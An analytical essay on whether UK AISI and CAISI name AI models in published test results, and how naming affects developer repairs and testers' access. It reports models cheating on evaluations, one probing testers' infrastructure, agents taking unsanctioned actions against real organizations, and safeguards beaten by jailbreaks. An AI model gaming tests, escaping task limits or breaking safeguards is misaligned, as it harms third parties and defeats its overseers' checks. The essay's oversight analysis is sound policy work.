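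Many of the charts show only the best score that any model had reached by a given date. If the leading model scores 40% and a later one scores 30%, the line stays at 40% and the weaker model doesn't appear. The leading model isn't named either. For example, UK AISI reports that in 2025 it tested the first model that could complete cyber tasks meant for people with over ten years' experience, but it doesn't say whose model it was.

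The safeguard results lose more without names. UK AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system they tested. For one leading model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that got it to answer requests about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack. The institute estimated that the second took about 40 times as much effort.

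Readers can't tell whether the two models came from the same developer. If they did, the gap shows that one company improved its product in half a year. If not, some or all of the gap might have existed from the start because one company had always taken safeguards more seriously. UK AISI presented the comparison as progress, but it also wrote that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems.

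UK AISI did name companies when it described better defenses. It cited OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, a training technique, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor a model's conversations for harmful content. It wrote that differences between systems usually depended on how much effort a company had put into its defenses and which systems it chose to protect most heavily, but it didn't name the companies whose safeguards were weak. Readers also can't assume that every OpenAI and Anthropic system was well protected, since a company may have strong defenses on one product and weak ones on another.

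UK AISI also took part in an international exercise that replaced model names with letters. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Models A and B acted as agents and Models C and D judged their behavior. A and C were closed models, available only through the developer, and B and D were open-weight.

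Seah and colleagues wrote that test results were not their main focus, because the exercise was about how to test agents. Model names matter less for that purpose, since a finding that automated judges disagree with human ones is useful whichever models produced it. Another team would still need the names to repeat the test, though. Readers may also be able to identify the models despite the labels, because Model B officially supports English, French and Hindi among the languages tested, which narrows down the small open-weight models it could be.

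### Named tests of cyber abilities

UK AISI became much more willing to name models in 2026, at least when it wrote about cyber skills. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, the institute reported better results on capture-the-flag challenges and a significant improvement on multi-step attack simulations. A few weeks later it published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it described as the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish.

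The institute then named both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in a publication about trends. In November 2025 it had estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, both models had "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend. Five months earlier, the Trends Report had described a comparable milestone without naming the model.

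UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 1 December, covers those two OpenAI models and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute tested them on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted attack route. The accompanying blog post reports in its title that both Astra models solved it. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off during the tests, so the results show what the models could do without them but don't measure how well the safeguards work.

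A developer might welcome the publicity when a government institute confirms that its model solved the hardest test available, even if the same result worries people who defend networks. But UK AISI has also named OpenAI in less welcome findings. On 28 September 2026, it reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. In November 2025, it had published alignment tests of three named Claude models, including a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5. These tests look for behavior that goes against a developer's or user's intentions.

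### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI has published named evaluations of Chinese models. It evaluated DeepSeek V3.1 in 2025, and then Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released that November. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, comes close to a ranking of named models. CAISI compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on nine tests, then combined the results using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method gives each model a capability level and each task a difficulty level. A model's estimated chance of success on a task rises with its capability relative to the task's difficulty.

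GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Opus 4.6 scored 999, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749. On this scale, each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it more than nine times in ten. Given the error margins, the order of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini is uncertain.

Naming the models mattered here because CAISI was checking a public claim. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. It also found that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, which is useful to customers and favorable to DeepSeek. Readers could not have used either finding if the report had left out the models' names.

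CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also covers safeguards, and it names all the models, including the American ones. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when the testers added a public jailbreak. It never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working exploit but lacked such openly malicious wording. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison, but less often than the other Chinese models.

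### Publications that do both

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) names Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 in its written results but pools the leading American models. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" averaged 28.5. The averages show how far the Chinese models trail but not which American company is ahead.

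The institutes also reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to develop exploits. They published this on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot AI's own deadline for making the weights public. A developer can't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so a warning before then has some value. The institutes didn't state in the assessment whether they had told Moonshot AI first.

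Two days earlier, UK AISI had published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which covers five models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. It defined cheating as taking an action outside a task's scope or against its rules to reach a goal by a shortcut. The institute ran 475 tests on each model, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* reports that the institute found attempted cheating in 14.1% of GPT-5.4's runs and 7.8% of Mythos Preview's. That is about 67 and 37 runs, respectively.

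These rates are minimums, since the automated monitor that read the records could miss cases. UK AISI also lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so the monitor may have missed more cases for those two models and understated their rates relative to the others. The percentages alone don't show that limited access may have affected this comparison of named models.

In the most serious case in the same post, a model was given a task that a setup error had made impossible. It ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems, and set off a security alert. UK AISI reported that the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against weaker infrastructure. Although the institute published a named model's cheating rate, it didn't identify the model in this case or say whether it was one of the five in the study.

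UK AISI named two of the seven models it tested in its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026. The report describes agents that went beyond their task during a cyber test and took action against real people and organizations. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions and attributed 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no real-world harm from them. The report doesn't name the other five models, which had no recorded unsanctioned actions.

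The institute also gave the number of runs, which makes the attribution fairer. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). Even this comparison is shaky, because most of the cases belonged to one sustained line of activity and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one left behind. The counts alone, 17 against two, make the models look more reliably different than the evidence supports.

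UK AISI did not explain why it named the models in August and not in July. The August incident involved outsiders, including GitHub, which some of the agents used as a software platform, and a volunteer who had reviewed malicious code. They had a claim to know what had happened to them, and the incident could have become public through them anyway. In July the target was the institute's own infrastructure. The involvement of outsiders might explain why UK AISI named the models only in August, but a developer's request or a model's unreleased status could also explain it.

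### The publications side by side

The last column of the table shows who could have refused the testers access to the main models. For closed models this is the developer, who can refuse any access before release and can still refuse afterwards to provide a version with some safeguards off.

| Date | Institute | Subject | Named? | Who controlled access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek V3.1 | Yes | Nobody (open weights) |
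| November 2025 | UK AISI | Alignment of three Claude models | Yes | Anthropic |
| Late 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | Yes | Nobody (open weights) |
| December 2025 | UK AISI | Trends across more than 30 systems | Not in the main comparisons | Developers of the closed models |
| January 2026 | International network, including UK AISI | Agents, fraud and data leaks | No, four letters | Developers for two models, nobody for two |
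| April 2026 | UK AISI | Cyber skills of Mythos Preview | Yes | Anthropic |
| Spring 2026 | UK AISI | Cyber skills of GPT-5.5 | Yes | OpenAI |
| 1 May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes, with American rivals | Nobody (open weights) |
| May 2026 | UK AISI | Pace of progress in cyber skills | Two record-setting models | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 8 July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, including safeguards | Yes, with American rivals | Nobody (open weights) |
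| July 2026 | UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks | Yes | Nobody for the open-weight models |
| 21 July 2026 | UK AISI | Cheating by five models | Yes, except in the most serious case | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 23 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Chinese models yes, American models pooled | Moonshot AI, until it released the weights |
| August 2026 | UK AISI | Unsanctioned actions in a cyber test | Two of seven models | Anthropic and OpenAI, for the two named |
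| 28 September 2026 | UK AISI | Unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulations | Yes | OpenAI |
| 1 December 2026 | UK AISI | Three OpenAI models on Zero Energy | Yes | OpenAI |

A clear majority of the publications in the table name the model, but the table includes only what the institutes chose to publish. Most of CAISI's evaluations, for instance, don't appear here. If an institute keeps its most awkward results private, the published ones will make it look more willing to name developers than it is.

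### Weak safeguards

The Trends Report is the best evidence that testers prefer not to name a model when its safeguards fail. In it, UK AISI credited two companies with better techniques but did not name the owners of weak systems. The cyber evaluations that name OpenAI's newest models tested capability with the safeguards switched off, so they were unlikely to embarrass the company by revealing a jailbreak.

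Naming a model before a fault is repaired could alert attackers to the fault, which is a reason to wait. That reason weakens once the fault is repaired. It was also fairly weak for the model that was compromised in 10 minutes, because the attack relied on a vulnerability that was already public.

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is a strong counterexample because it gives safeguard results for several companies by name, and the Kimi K3 assessment is another. UK AISI also named DeepSeek V4 Pro when it reported that its testers got around the model's occasional refusals just by asking again. The joint report of November 2024 had already given high jailbreak rates for Claude, a closed model that the institutes had tested before release.

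However, most of these exceptions concern Chinese open-weight models. The American models named in the GLM-5.2 report answered fewer sensitive biology questions than GLM-5.2 did, so that comparison favored them. The Claude report is the clearest case here of testers publishing a bad safeguard result for a developer whose cooperation they needed. The testers therefore seem most cautious when the result is poor and they work with the developer, rather than reluctant to discuss safeguards in general.

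Testers still name the model in some unfavorable reports. Unsanctioned behavior by an agent is at least as embarrassing as a jailbreak, yet in 2026 UK AISI repeatedly named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models when reporting it. On 23 October, it published a further post on the causes of the Mythos 5 incident. Testers may treat the two differently because a report of bad behavior is less useful to an attacker than a report of a weak safeguard.

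### Rankings of rival developers

Many of UK AISI's named publications each cover one developer. The alignment tests of November 2025 compare Claude models with each other, and the reports of September and December 2026 do the same for OpenAI models. A company can tolerate such a report more easily because customers don't learn from it that a competitor did better. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the institutes similarly used a pooled American score, which showed that American companies led without ranking them. The institutes may also doubt that their tests rank models fairly, as they warned in the joint reports of 2024.

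But the institutes have also published comparisons that name models from different companies. In CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored well above Anthropic's Opus 4.6, though Opus 4.6 was the older model. The GLM-5.2 report compares rival models from the US and China, and UK AISI's cheating study gives rates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models side by side.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is another exception. Its short summary refers only to "frontier closed models", but the institute named them in the full post. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Readers could not have checked these gaps without the names, because each gap depends on which closed model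 matched which open one.

Whether testers name a model seems to depend more on the purpose of the comparison than on the number of companies in it. They name rivals when they compare a particular model with known products. When they describe the field as a whole, they can pool the scores and lose less information, as in the Trends Report.

### Models that need no consent

CAISI's reports on Chinese models are the simplest support for the idea that testers name models freely when they don't depend on the developer. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud servers it controlled, so neither Z.ai nor DeepSeek could have stopped the tests.

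Dependence on developers can't fully explain why testers leave names out, because they have named many models that they could test only with a developer's help. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards disabled, then published the capability scores of each named model. UK AISI did much the same with OpenAI's Astra models. These cases are hard to reconcile with that explanation unless the developers had agreed to publication or expected to benefit from it.

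Independence does not always lead to naming, either. Two of the four lettered models in the international exercise were open-weight. UK AISI also tested open-weight models released between January and September 2025 and found them six to ten months behind the best closed ones. It kept those evaluations internal and mentioned the result only in July 2026, without naming the models. The color-coded results of May 2024 also covered models that anyone could already use.

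In every CAISI report discussed here, the institute mainly evaluates a Chinese model and measures how far it trails the American frontier. CAISI may name these models because it needs no consent from their developers, or because its purpose is to track Chinese progress, which would make little sense without names. Since the models are both Chinese and open-weight, readers can't tell the two motives apart from the reports. CAISI also names American models, but mostly as the standard the Chinese model has not yet reached.

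A change over time complicates all three explanations. UK AISI did not name the first model to complete expert-level cyber tasks in 2025, but it named Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 when they set new records a few months later. All these results concerned capability, and none required ranking rival companies. The institute may have changed its policy, obtained the developers' permission, or decided that the risk had become serious enough that defenders needed to know which models were involved.

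## Does naming a developer make it act?

By the end of 2026, UK AISI and CAISI had named more than a dozen models in their publications. If publicity leads developers to fix problems, some of those models' developers should have made changes soon afterward because of it, but a clear case is hard to find. Developers did fix problems, but the fixes they have explained mostly followed private reports or their own discoveries. Better evidence that naming works comes from other fields, where researchers could compare organizations exposed to publicity with similar ones that weren't.

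### From a published name to a repair

A developer that receives a bad result in private can take its time over the repair, because nobody outside is waiting for it. Publication under its name lets customers, journalists and legislators respond, and a rival's sales staff can bring the fault up in meetings. The developer has a reason to make the repair if it expects these reactions to hurt it more than the repair would.

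Investors can react too. *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* (Telang and Wattal, 2005) estimated that a software company's shares lost about 0.6% of their value when a security flaw was announced, and more if the company had no patch ready. Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when the institutes reported on them in 2024, so their investors could react to a bad result only in slower ways, such as at the next funding round.

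This pressure builds only if outsiders notice the finding, understand it and can compare it with results for other products. The developer must also be able to fix the fault. The joint report on Claude in November 2024 did poorly on all these counts. Its safeguard figures were deep in a technical document, with no competitor's results for comparison, and there was no simple fix. UK AISI later found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, so the most any developer could realistically offer was safeguards that took longer to break.

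### Companies named in a facial-analysis audit

The closest precedent in AI concerns much simpler systems. In February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They named the companies whose products they tested: IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

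In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, two companies the first audit had not covered. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
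| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. The two companies that weren't named still had error rates about as high as the named companies' original rates. This looks like strong evidence that naming companies makes them act, and most of it holds up on closer examination.

The comparison has two gaps, though. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos at the time of the first audit, so they may have been improving too, from a worse starting point. The auditors had also sent their results to IBM, Microsoft and Megvii before publishing, so the study can't separate the effect of being named from the effect of being told. It includes no company that received its results privately and stayed anonymous, which is the case that matters for a government institute.

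Later evidence helps with the first gap. By October 2019, *Actionable Auditing* had named Amazon, which publicly disputed the audit but also released a new version of its software. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) then tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. No earlier audit had covered Clarifai. In gender classification, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of four groups (divided by sex and skin tone) was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai. Amazon's result is not directly comparable with its 2018 score because the photographs were different, but it is consistent with companies improving after an audit names them.

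In the same test, Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points when their software guessed people's ages, a task no audit had publicized. Raji and colleagues suggested that audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that auditors publicly test. The age results don't prove this, because Clarifai had never faced an audit and its gap was only 11 points, but a company under pressure over one number has an obvious incentive to improve it.

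*Gender Shades* is also famous partly because companies responded to it. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with examples from journalism, government and elsewhere. They found it fairly uncommon for audits to lead to the results auditors wanted, such as a redesigned product or a change in company policy.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

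The strongest study of publicity comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications when an inspection led to a fine above a cutoff ($40,000 in most regions, $45,000 in the others). *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff as a natural experiment. A factory fined $41,000 is probably about as dangerous as one fined $39,000, but OSHA was more likely to publicize the first.

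Johnson explained the calculation in an earlier draft, also called *Regulation by Shaming* (2017). He looked at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometers of the fined one. Inspectors later found 0.45 fewer violations per inspection near facilities just above the cutoff than near those just below it. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points, so the effect of an actual press release had to be larger: 0.45 divided by 0.26, or about 1.7 fewer violations. That is 73% below the average of 2.36 without a press release.

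Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the effect disappeared when Johnson replaced the real cutoff with arbitrary ones, and it did not appear at nearby workplaces in other sectors. Inspections prompted by serious accidents also fell by nearly half over the next three years. In the published article, Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. His estimate in the draft was 40 or more.

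These numbers are for workplaces near the publicized one. The draft found a large improvement at the publicized workplace itself, but called it only suggestive because the sample was small. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020) made the firmer claim that press releases had the same effect on the offending employer as on nearby ones.

The improvement occurred only where unions were strong, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), probably because workers there could use bad publicity to make demands. Customers sometimes acted too. Starbucks dropped a flavoring supplier one week after an OSHA press release about it, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. A former head of OSHA told Johnson that company lawyers said their clients feared the press release more than the fine.

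### Disclosure and software patches

Private and public reporting can be compared in software security, although public reports there disclose the flaw and not just the company's name. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) studied how long vendors took to repair flaws. They estimated that public disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment.

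*Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog Shape of Code, reanalyzed data from 2001 to 2003 that Arora and colleagues had shared. In the raw data, publicly disclosed flaws actually stayed unpatched for longer than privately disclosed ones. A likely reason is that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors patch those first whether or not the public knows. But after a rough adjustment for severity and other differences, private flaws took about 35% longer to patch than public ones, or 63% longer in a revised model. Neither model fitted the data well, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

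Anyone comparing AI developers could make the same mistake. If testers report the worst faults privately and developers hurry to fix them, private reporting will look more effective than publicity, even if publicity would have led them to fix the same faults faster.

Disclosing a flaw also pressures the vendor to protect its customers as well as its reputation, because attackers can use the flaw once it is public. A report that names Claude but withholds the wording of the attack, as the joint report did, creates much less of this pressure.

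### When hospital report cards did harm

Publishing scores can also push people to improve them in ways that hurt those the publicity was meant to help. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and by surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but doctors knew things about their patients that the adjustment missed, so a surgeon could get a better score by avoiding the riskiest cases.

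Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly patients in the two states with patients elsewhere, before and after the report cards. In the 2002 working paper, bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those in other states, by 2.4% to 5.3% on measures of earlier hospital use, while heart attack patients as a whole did not. The additional operations went to healthier people. Among heart attack patients who had been in the hospital during the previous year, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%.

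Dranove and colleagues judged that the report cards left patients worse off over the period they studied, though they warned that they had measured only short-run effects. They found the harm by following everyone who might have needed surgery. Death rates fell among people who had the surgery, so looking only at that group would have suggested that the report cards worked. They also found a benefit, since more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals.

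### What carries over to AI

A developer that wants a lower compliance rate can make its model refuse more biology questions, including harmless ones, which is the AI equivalent of turning away sick patients. Its published score improves, but users lose answers to legitimate questions, and the score doesn't record that loss. Testers can guard against this by also reporting how often a model refuses harmless requests. A developer can also train its model to resist a public collection of harmful requests, such as HarmBench, without making it much safer against other requests. Microsoft and Amazon may similarly have improved on gender but not on age.

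The OSHA study suggests that publicity needs an audience with some leverage. AI developers have large business customers and government buyers who could ask for fixes as a condition of a contract, and employees who are hard to replace. It's less clear that these people read technical reports by government institutes. An OSHA press release was also much easier to understand, because it reported a broken rule and the amount of the fine. The joint reports of 2024 set no pass mark, so readers had to decide whether a result was bad.

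The effect of naming is also harder to detect if it spreads to developers that weren't named, as Johnson found it did with neighbors. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, and they presumably read what government testers publish about one another. If a bad report on Anthropic led OpenAI to strengthen its own safeguards, the two companies might improve at the same pace, and a comparison between them would wrongly suggest that naming had no effect.

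### Reactions to the two publications of 2024

The closest thing to a test within AI is a comparison of UK AISI's results from May and November 2024. UK AISI reported weak safeguards both times but named the developer only in November. The anonymized results seem to have received more general press coverage. In May, Engadget, TechRadar, Infosecurity Magazine and others reported that popular chatbots were easy to jailbreak. There was less coverage of the November findings about Claude's safeguards.

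The May post's warning about safeguards was simpler and easier to find, which probably explains the difference. Naming a developer puts little pressure on it when the finding is hard to spot. Timing is a less likely explanation, because the May results came out a day before the Seoul summit and the November report a day before the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco.

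Anonymity did change what developers had to explain in May. The Guardian reported general safety statements from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, but could not match any of them to a result. No company had to explain the weak safeguards of the model labeled Green. In November, a journalist could have asked Anthropic directly about Claude's 77.8% compliance rate.

Anthropic strengthened its safeguards after November, but it had begun that work earlier. In August 2024 it announced a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, to test an unreleased safeguard system. In early February 2025 it presented its Constitutional Classifiers. In its own automated test, attacks on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model the joint report had covered, succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them.

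This work began before the November report, so the report was not its origin, though it may have added urgency. The classifiers also didn't directly address the report's main finding. They focused on chemical, biological and similar weapons, while the published figures came from HarmBench and a set of requests about crime. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could no longer rule out that they were needed, given the model's improved knowledge of such weapons. This followed the company's policy of adding safeguards as its models become more capable, and it could have taken the same step if the joint report had identified its model only as "Purple".

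### Repairs after private reports

There is much better evidence of developers fixing problems that testers reported to them privately. On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of their work with the two institutes. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes weaknesses that the testers found in its classifiers. In one case, an attack that disguised harmful conversations worked across many requests, and Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguard system instead of blocking only that attack.

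OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent could take over the session and impersonate the user on other sites. The attack succeeded about 50% of the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report. UK AISI also sent the company more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of them led to changes.

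The testers could find these faults partly because they had information the public lacked. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits the companies with providing non-public tools and details of their safeguards. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, testers also worked with early versions of Anthropic's safeguards, when the company could still change them before launch.

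CAISI presented the two accounts as evidence of concrete security improvements. The accounts show that developers will make repairs without a public report, sometimes very quickly. But the companies chose which repairs to describe, and would be unlikely to blog about a fault they had ignored. A company would also want to fix flaws like those in ChatGPT Agent anyway, because they exposed its customers to theft. Private reporting may work less well for a fault that is expensive to repair and mainly harms people who aren't customers.

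The possibility of publicity may have helped as well. The institutes had already published reports under a developer's name, so by 2025 both companies knew they were willing to do it. A private report is more persuasive when the tester might later publish. The 2025 accounts can't separate this effect from that of the companies' own interest in secure products.

### The order of events in 2026

In 2026 developers took some drastic steps around the time of government reports that named them, but the timing alone doesn't show that the reports prompted those steps. On 21 July, UK AISI published cheating rates for five models, including two of Anthropic's. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations from 23 July and described the halt in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) at the end of August.

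A different cause better explains the halt. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured cyber tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Discovering such a problem gives a company much more reason to stop similar tests at once than a modest cheating rate does. UK AISI's own incident report named Anthropic's Mythos 5, but it came out in August, too late for the publicity to have caused the halt. The institute might have warned the company privately beforehand, but that would favor private reporting.

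OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra raises a similar problem. It can hardly have been a response to publicity about UK AISI's finding that the earlier GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, because UK AISI reported that finding on 28 September, the same day news of the decision broke. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, attributed the decision to internal tests in which the newer model did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set. The two findings are similar enough that one might have reinforced the other, especially if OpenAI had seen the British results before publication.

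OpenAI also strengthened its security after its own agents breached a research environment. It now uses AI models to search its systems for routes an attacker could take, such as unnecessary permissions or configuration errors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. Incidents like these give a developer stronger reasons to act than a test score does, because real systems are at risk and the company may have to answer to the people affected.

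### Responses from people other than the developer

Naming a model can be useful even if its developer does nothing. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was better at simulated cyberattacks than earlier models. Anthropic had no fault to fix, and the people who most needed to act were network defenders. A bank's security team, for instance, could use the result to decide how quickly to patch its systems, and would want to know which model to watch and who could use it.

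Governments did act on advanced cyber abilities that spring. The American executive order of 2 June created a voluntary testing scheme less than two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Between the two, UK AISI published evaluations naming that model and GPT-5.5, which could have influenced the order. But Anthropic had already drawn attention to its model, and officials also had access to classified information and to the companies.

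Any cyber agency or bank supervisor that issued a warning after April could likewise have been responding to Anthropic's announcement, UK AISI's evaluation or both. The evaluation added independent confirmation, since UK AISI, unlike Anthropic, has no commercial interest in making the model sound powerful. Evidence that this confirmation made a difference would have to be a warning or an internal decision that relied specifically on UK AISI's results.

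## Has naming developers cost government testers their access to models?

Developers named in unfavorable test results could withhold their next models, leaving testers with less to report. UK AISI did not get early access to a major Anthropic model in September 2026, weeks after it had linked the previous version to unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. But the explanations that officials and Anthropic gave at the time concerned American policy, not the institute's publications.

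### What a developer weighs

A developer that submits a model gets free expert testing and perhaps some goodwill from the government, but risks a bad finding. It should submit if the benefit of testing plus what it would lose by refusing is greater than the expected loss from publication. That expected loss is the chance of a bad finding multiplied by what the developer would lose if testers published it.

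The following numbers are invented for illustration. Testing is worth 10 to the developer, and the chance of a bad finding is 0.3. If testers published the finding under the developer's name, the developer would lose 50. If they published it as the result of one of five unnamed models, suspicion would spread evenly over the five developers, so this developer would lose only 10.

| | Named | One of five unnamed models |
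|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from publication | 0.3 × 50 = 15 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| Benefit of testing | 10 | 10 |
| Choice if refusing costs nothing | Refuse | Submit |
| Choice if refusing costs 6 | Submit (16 against 15) | Submit |

If refusing carries no penalty, this developer submits to testing when the results are anonymous but refuses when they name it. If the penalty is greater than 5, it submits even when named. The penalty could come from journalists who ask what the company is hiding, customers who insist on independent tests, or a government that might respond with binding rules.

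Anonymity may reassure developers less than the table suggests. The table's 3 counts only the suspicion from a developer's own bad finding, but the developer would also share the suspicion from its four rivals' findings. If each rival has the same 0.3 chance of a bad finding, that adds 4 × 3 = 12, for a total of 15, the same as under naming. If readers know which companies took part, a developer can avoid all of this suspicion by refusing to take part, so anonymity also discourages participation. If readers don't know, as in May 2024, they suspect every well-known developer anyway, and refusing removes only the 3.

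Naming also deters some developers more than others. With these figures, and if refusing carries no penalty, a developer submits a model under its own name only if it thinks the chance of a bad finding is below 0.2, since 0.2 × 50 = 10. The developers that stay away have the most reason to expect a bad finding, and safety testers would most like to examine their models.

On the other hand, a good result published under the developer's name is useful publicity. If that publicity is worth 10, a 0.7 chance of it raises the expected benefit of testing from 10 to 17, which is more than the expected loss of 15. Testers may also examine the model after its release without asking the developer. If there is an even chance that they would publish the same finding anyway, refusing avoids only half of the expected loss, or 7.5, which is less than the 10 that testing is worth even without the publicity.

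### Access before UK AISI named anyone

Developers were slow to give UK AISI access to their models well before it named any of them. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed a plan for governments to test new models before release, but the plan was not legally binding. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given the institute early access, though Google DeepMind was a partial exception. Meta's Nick Clegg told Politico that companies could not go through separate procedures in every country and that Meta worked mainly with the American institute.

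The institute's policy of February 2024 had no rule about naming developers, so a developer could already have feared being named in a report. But Clegg complained about duplicated work, which would be just as much of a nuisance if the tester never published anything.

Access improved over the next few months. By 20 May UK AISI had tested at least one unreleased model, and it tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June. The institute had so far published only anonymized results, which may have helped persuade the companies. The embarrassing press coverage may also have helped, by making it more damaging to refuse. Both happened that spring, so it's hard to tell which mattered more.

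Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with US AISI in August 2024. The agreements' terms on publication are not public, but the companies may have agreed then to reports that name them.

### Access after the first named reports

Anthropic kept giving government testers access to its models after the joint report of November 2024, even though the report's poor safeguard results for Claude gave it a good reason to stop. In 2025 it let both institutes probe its safeguards, and UK AISI tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, then published the results under the model's name.

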